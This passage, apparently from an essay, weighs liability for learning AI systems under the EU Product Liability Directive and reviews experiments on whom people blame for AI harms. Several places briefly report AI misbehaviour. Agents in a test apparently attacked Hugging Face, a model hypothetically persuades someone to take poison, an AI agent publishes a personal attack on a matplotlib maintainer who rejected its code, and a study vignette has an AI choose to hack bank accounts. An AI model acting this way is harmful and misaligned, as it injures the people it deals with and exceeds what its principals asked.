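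| The program changed after we sold it | Usually no defence while the company can still update it (Article 11) |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect | A valid defence, unless national law removes it (Articles 11 and 18) |

Under the traditional rule Matthias describes, the company could pass responsibility to the hospital by supplying a proper manual. Under the Directive, a court considers the instructions and warnings when deciding whether the program was defective. If it was, the company cannot tell the patient to claim against the hospital instead.

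Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, or the loss of private data. The executive who missed his meeting because the lift kept him waiting could not claim for that. Hugging Face is a company, so it could not use the Directive against OpenAI. OpenAI could probably also argue that it had not yet put the agents on the market, since they were taking part in its own test.

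### What counts as a defect

The Directive makes producers pay only for harm caused by defective products. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Suppose a patient has no pacemaker, and her cancer is one of the 6 in 100 that the program was expected to miss. No radiologist finds every cancer, so a court might decide that she was entitled to a program about as good as a doctor, and that she got one. If so, she has no claim under the Directive.

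She does have an argument, because when a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, Article 7 requires courts to take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is an easy case, but a screening program that everyone expects to make some errors is harder. She couldn't rely on the company's next version, even if it caught her tumour, because a better product does not by itself make the old one defective.

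Suppose instead that the hospital counts 12 misses in every 100 cancers, against the 6 that the company promised. That suggests a defect, but 6 of the 12 patients would have gone undiagnosed even if the program had worked as promised, and nobody can tell which 6. For any one of the 12, the chance that the defect caused the miss is only a half. Under Article 10, if a product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it, and the company must prove otherwise.

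The patient also gets help with the evidence, most of which the company holds. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the program was defective. If the science makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The company may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

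### Learning after the sale

In 2019 Burton and colleagues worried that victims would have to show that a defect was already present when the product left the manufacturer. This is a serious obstacle when the system keeps learning. The new Directive keeps a defence for defects that probably arose later, but a manufacturer cannot use it if the defect lies in software it still controls or results from its failure to supply a safety update. It counts as in control as long as it can supply updates, even if it sends none.

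The manufacturer of Matthias's lift argued that the controller had changed its own parameters since installation. That argument would now fail if a passenger were injured and the manufacturer could still update the controller. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), a guide by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, lists defects from an AI system's continuous learning among those for which manufacturers may be liable while they retain control.

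If the maker of the robot dog that learned to gallop has no way to update it, the parents of the injured child could argue that the defect was the dog's ability to learn a dangerous way of moving, which it had when they bought it. Article 7 supports this argument because it requires courts to consider the effect of a product's ability to go on learning. The Directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Unpredictability therefore counts against the producer under these rules, whereas Matthias treated it as an excuse.

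### The defect that nobody could discover

Article 11 includes what lawyers call the development risk defence, which looks much like Matthias's argument. A producer escapes liability if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. A company might hope to use this defence whenever its program has learned something that nobody understands.

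In 1997 the European Union's highest court held that the similar defence in the 1985 rules depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible, not on what the particular producer knew. As an example of inaccessible knowledge, an adviser to the court described a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which nobody could expect a European company to have read.

Article 11 does not mention cost either. A company may reasonably have declined to pay for the 300,000 scans that would have exposed a rare failure. But the defect was scientifically discoverable, so on a natural reading the defence fails. A producer can therefore have taken due care and still have to pay compensation.

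An English case from 2001 is close to the lung company's situation. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but the blood service argued that it had no test at the time to show which bags did. The judge held that the defence does not cover a known danger, even if producers cannot find it in the individual item. He also held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood. If courts in the European Union reason the same way, the lung company cannot use the defence for its ordinary misses, because it measured their rate before release. It would have to argue that such misses are not defects.

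A German case from 1995 is less useful to patients. A bottle of mineral water exploded because of a fine crack, and the country's highest civil court held that the defence does not cover stray flaws in single items. But the court left the defence available for design flaws, and a learned error is more like one of those because it is usually present in every copy of a program.

The pacemaker patient's case depends on how a court describes the defect. Nobody could have discovered before release that the program misreads scans showing this new device, but anyone could have discovered that unfamiliar implants can cause it to misread scans. The English judge's approach favours the second, broader description.

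The defence also depends on the date at which knowledge is judged. Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Counting only the time of release, as a company will prefer, would make the words about control redundant. If the later period counts, the defence might protect the company against a claim by the first patient with the new pacemaker, but not by one who arrives a year later, after scans have become available and the company has had time to send an update.

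Fine-tuning on insecure code is a harder case. Suppose a company released a model trained this way in 2024, before Betley and his colleagues published, and the model persuaded someone to take poison. The company would have a strong defence, because nobody then knew that insecure code could have such an effect. The victim's family could reply that anyone who asked the model a few harmless questions would have seen the problem within a day. Courts have yet to decide, for learned errors, whether a defect "could be discovered" when the method existed but nobody had a reason to use it.

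I think the defence brings the gap back, but only for new kinds of failure and only until somebody describes them. The first people harmed by such a failure bear the loss. Article 8 allows countries to set up special schemes to compensate people when no one is liable, preferably without public money. Hilbert describes an American model, a vaccine injury fund financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury.

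Countries can also remove the defence. Finland and Luxembourg never allowed it under the 1985 rules, and Article 18 lets states keep such laws if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. A state removing it for the first time must limit the change to specific product categories and justify it by the public interest. Medical software that learns would be an obvious candidate. Eversheds Sutherland reports that Hungary has limited the defence for medicines.

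### National laws at the deadline

A directive binds governments, so a patient generally cannot rely on it in a claim against a company until her country has passed a law to carry it out. About two months before the deadline of 9 December 2026, according to Eversheds Sutherland, only Hungary and Croatia had finished. Twelve countries had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress. Germany published its new law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and safety authorities. The Irish government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that the government had not published a draft.

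National laws will also differ in places. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof, which makes claims easier. Italy has gone beyond product liability. Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework* describes a decree, in force since 30 September 2026, that gives anyone harmed by an AI system a right to evidence, a rebuttable presumption of causation and a direct claim against the liability insurer. The United Kingdom's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products, but its final report is not due until late 2027.

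The European Union also planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that recent incidents with AI agents, some of them during testing, have renewed calls for such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported on 26 October that members of the European Parliament disagree about them. A Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." But strict liability has covered exploding chargers since the 1980s, and new rules would matter more for harm like the attack on Hugging Face.

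### Four American cases

In all four American cases that Hilbert reviews, the claimants accuse a company of wrongdoing, so none settles what a careful producer owes. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a jury awarded damages over the design of Instagram and YouTube and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm's recommendations are the platform's own expression, so the law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts did not apply. Other appeals courts disagree, and the Supreme Court had not resolved the disagreement when Hilbert published his article in October 2026. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which concerns software that screens job applicants, the court's 2024 ruling only allowed the claim to proceed. It did not hold the company liable, although Hilbert writes that it did. *Garcia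 v. Character Technologies* followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot. In 2025 the judge declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle.

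## Do people blame producers less when a machine has learned its behaviour?

Juries decide many American claims against producers, as in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, so companies have reason to care whom ordinary people blame. The question also matters for Matthias's argument, because he presents the traditional rule as a description of what people already do. If ordinary people think as he does, they should blame a company less when its machine learned its mistake than when its machine followed written rules. Researchers have tested parts of this by giving people short stories about an error and asking them to rate everyone involved.

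### The same error with and without learning

The most direct comparison is in *When Algorithms Fail* (2021), in which Srinivasan and Abi told 310 adults that Twitter had mistakenly shown some users offensive tweets. One group read that employees chose which tweets to display, and another that algorithms did. A third read that machine-learning algorithms did, with an explanation that these learn from past data. Everyone then rated Twitter on five scales, such as bad to good. People thought worse of the company when a learning algorithm had made the error (an average of 4.21) than when an ordinary algorithm had (4.76). The average for employees was 4.20, about the same as for the learning algorithm.

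The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and chance alone would produce one this large about once in a hundred times. But this is a single experiment, and it measured attitudes to a brand, not blame. Twitter both built and ran the algorithm, so the result doesn't show whether people were judging it as producer or as operator. The story also gives no details of how carefully Twitter tested the algorithm.

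Srinivasan and Abi think people see more of a mind in an algorithm that learns, and therefore hold it more responsible for the harm and think worse of the company. They did not measure this in the Twitter experiment, but they did in another, where 251 adults read that either employees or an algorithm had caused a cruise-control defect in Fiat Chrysler cars. Participants who saw more of a mind behind the error held its source more responsible, and those who held the source more responsible liked the company less. Together, these two steps lowered the company's rating by about 0.11 for each extra point of perceived mind. However, among people who assigned the same responsibility, each extra point went with a rating about 0.31 higher. On balance, people who saw more of a mind thought better of the company, so the explanation may be wrong.

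In a further experiment, 372 adults read that an investment company had lost its customers' money. The company's average rating was 4.25 when an unnamed algorithm had made the error and 3.74 when the algorithm was called Charles. This drop was nearly as large as the one for machine learning at Twitter. A name doesn't change what a company could have known or prevented, so participants were probably not just judging control and knowledge. The words "machine learning" may have affected ratings in a similar way.

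### When a person also made a mistake

A producer can often point to a person who should have stopped the machine. Awad, Levine and six co-authors (2020) asked Americans about invented crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the main cases, either a person or an automated system drives, and the other is supposed to step in if the driver makes a mistake. Participants rated each side from 0 to 100 on how blameworthy it was and how far it had caused the death. For the machine's side, they rated either the car or the company that designed it, and the analysis combined the two.

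When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, with no reliable difference between person and machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the person more. The table shows how much more in the second to fifth experiments.

| Experiment | Participants | What they read | Extra blame on the person (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 382 | A short description of the crash | 17.5 |
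| Third | 389 | The same, but the car had to hit either one person or five | 3.6 |
| Fourth | 375 | A realistic newspaper article | 10.7 |
| Fifth | 2,000 | A realistic newspaper article | 2.6 |

The fifth experiment repeated the fourth with a nationally representative sample, and the difference fell by three quarters. Awad and Levine expect juries to be too lenient with car makers when both drivers err, and suggest that federal rules may be needed. A gap of 2.6 points is weak support for this, especially as participants in the fifth experiment still gave the machine's side about 66 points.

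Another of their comparisons supports them better. When the machine drove alone and killed the pedestrian, participants gave its side 75.6 points of blame. When it made the same mistake while a careless person was supposed to be supervising, they gave its side 59.5, about 16 points less. If people judge hospital cases in the same way, they would blame the lung company less for a missed tumour when a doctor had also missed it on the scan.

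Awad and Levine compared machines with people, and their results don't show whether it matters that a machine has learned. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, came closer to testing this by varying how much an AI system decided for itself. They ran five online experiments with British and American participants, who read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. In the second experiment, about 160 people each read one of three versions of the story.

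| What happened | Blame of the user (0 to 100) | Blame of the AI (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking banks | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's blame could have fallen just because the user ordered a crime in the first version and made an innocent request in the second, rather than because the AI decided more. Between the second and third versions the AI became much more independent, yet the user's blame hardly changed. People gave the user nearly 50 points even when the AI had come up with the whole plan.

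The third experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to hack banks, participants gave the AI about 26 points, roughly half of what they gave a person who made the same request of an AI. They may think that someone who sets a machine to work is responsible for what it does in a way that someone who asks another adult to do something is not. Or they may just be reluctant to blame machines.

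### What people hold against the developer

Carro and Lagnado's fourth experiment, with about 160 people, added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the developer learned from tests that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors, and the user ordered the hacking. In the other, the developer skipped the tests, and the user asked only for money but left the system unsupervised. The first developer resembles the lung company that hid a weakness, and the second resembles the one that never looked for it.

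Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm in both versions. Adding the developer to the story lowered their ratings of the user, especially the one who had asked only for money, but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. They did not judge the developer that ignored its test results significantly more harshly than the one that ran no tests. But with about 80 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more, assuming a standard deviation of 30. The user's conduct also differed between the versions.

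In the version where the user ordered the hacking, participants thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the outcome. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have been thinking of general foresight, that the system could attack banks, rather than foresight of this user's particular hack. If so, people ordinarily judge by something like the looser version of the knowledge condition. This remains a guess, because participants did not have to say which kind of foresight they meant.

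Both developers were at fault, so the experiment shows little about the careful producer in Matthias's argument.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, asked what else affects blame, in three studies with 1,153 people. Participants read about AI systems whose decisions harmed someone, and rated how much they blamed the system, its developer and its user. They blamed developers and users heavily. A simple explanation from the system made no difference unless it revealed discrimination, for example by race or gender. Participants then blamed the developer and the user more, but not the system. Their blame of developers depended mainly on how unfair the decision seemed, and their blame of users more on how harmful it was.

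Participants in Lima and colleagues' studies didn't blame developers more when a system could explain itself. One might have expected them to if they agreed with Matthias, who thinks it matters a great deal that nobody can read a neural network's rules. But an explanation of one decision reveals little about what the developer knew before release, so participants may have had no reason to judge the developer differently. Lima and colleagues also tried and failed to vary how autonomous the system seemed, so we can't tell from their studies whether autonomy reduces blame of the developer.

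### What practitioners say about learning after release

People who build or study AI systems for a living may judge differently from the public. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) analysed interviews with 27 professionals about accountability, meaning having to explain one's conduct and face the consequences. Of these professionals, 13 had a technical background, 7 a legal one and 7 a mixed social and technical one, with an average of six years' experience.

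A researcher in responsible AI asked whether a developer who sets a model's initial parameters is still accountable after the model has learned from new data for six months while in use. The published extract does not include an answer. The lift manufacturer would say no. But six months is a long time for a developer to leave a model unchecked, and the question leaves out whether the developer could have tested the model again or stopped it.

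Others described why it is hard to assign blame. An AI engineer said that in traditional software one can find the line of code that caused a problem, whereas with AI it is hard to blame anyone. That is true of residual error, but not of every learned error. The head of a data science team said it is difficult to tell whether an algorithm learned a behaviour or the organisation intervened. If so, a company could blame learning for something its own staff did, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

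A professor of computer science said that if a dog bites you, you sue its owner, not the dog. Like Marino and Tamburrini's example of pet owners, this supports liability more than blame, and it doesn't settle whether the owner of a learning system is its producer or its operator.

These interviews show which arguments practitioners use, but not how common each view is. Nguyen and colleagues collected them for a broader project, so they did not ask all 27 interviewees about learning after release. Some of the interviewees also build such systems, and would benefit if people accepted that developers stop being accountable once a model starts to learn by itself.

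### What the ratings can and cannot show

Participants in these experiments may assign some blame simply because they are asked about it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the crash study, participants gave some blame to the makers of ordinary cars after crashes in which only the human driver had made a mistake. Someone who moves a slider to 20 may not think the company did anything wrong. A low rating for the producer of a learning system is therefore hard to interpret without a rating for the producer of an ordinary one to compare it with.

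Blame can also depend on how a story divides up the AI. In Carro and Lagnado's fifth experiment, a user again told an AI to make money, but the story split the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story treated the AI as one system, although the user's request was the same. A lawyer for a producer or an operator could use this effect by describing as many other contributors as possible.

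Real cases are messier than experiments, because participants in an experiment all read the same neutral account of events, while members of the public may see only one side's. In February 2026, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked to its blog rather than his account.

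The participants also knew that the crashes and thefts were invented. Awad and Levine point out that this may affect what people say they would do more than how they judge others. They also note that reports of a real accident contain upsetting details and that people hear other people's opinions before making up their minds. Jurors hear evidence for days and discuss it with each other, so ratings people give after reading one paragraph may not predict verdicts well.

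Even if we could predict exactly whom people will blame, that wouldn't show who deserves blame, because people can blame others unjustly. But the results matter to philosophers who appeal to ordinary practice, as Lauwaert and Oimann do when they defend blaming people who take risks. So far, the results suggest that people readily blame developers who ignored or skipped tests, roughly as Lauwaert and Oimann would expect.

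A better test of Matthias's claim would compare how people judge two companies that tested their products equally thoroughly, measured the same error rate and caused the same harm. One company's engineers wrote the rules, while the other's system learned them. In two further versions, both companies would be careless. Participants would rate blame separately from the duty to pay compensation. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30, researchers would need about 565 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between any two. That makes 2,260 in all, slightly more than the 2,000 who took part in the last of the crash experiments.
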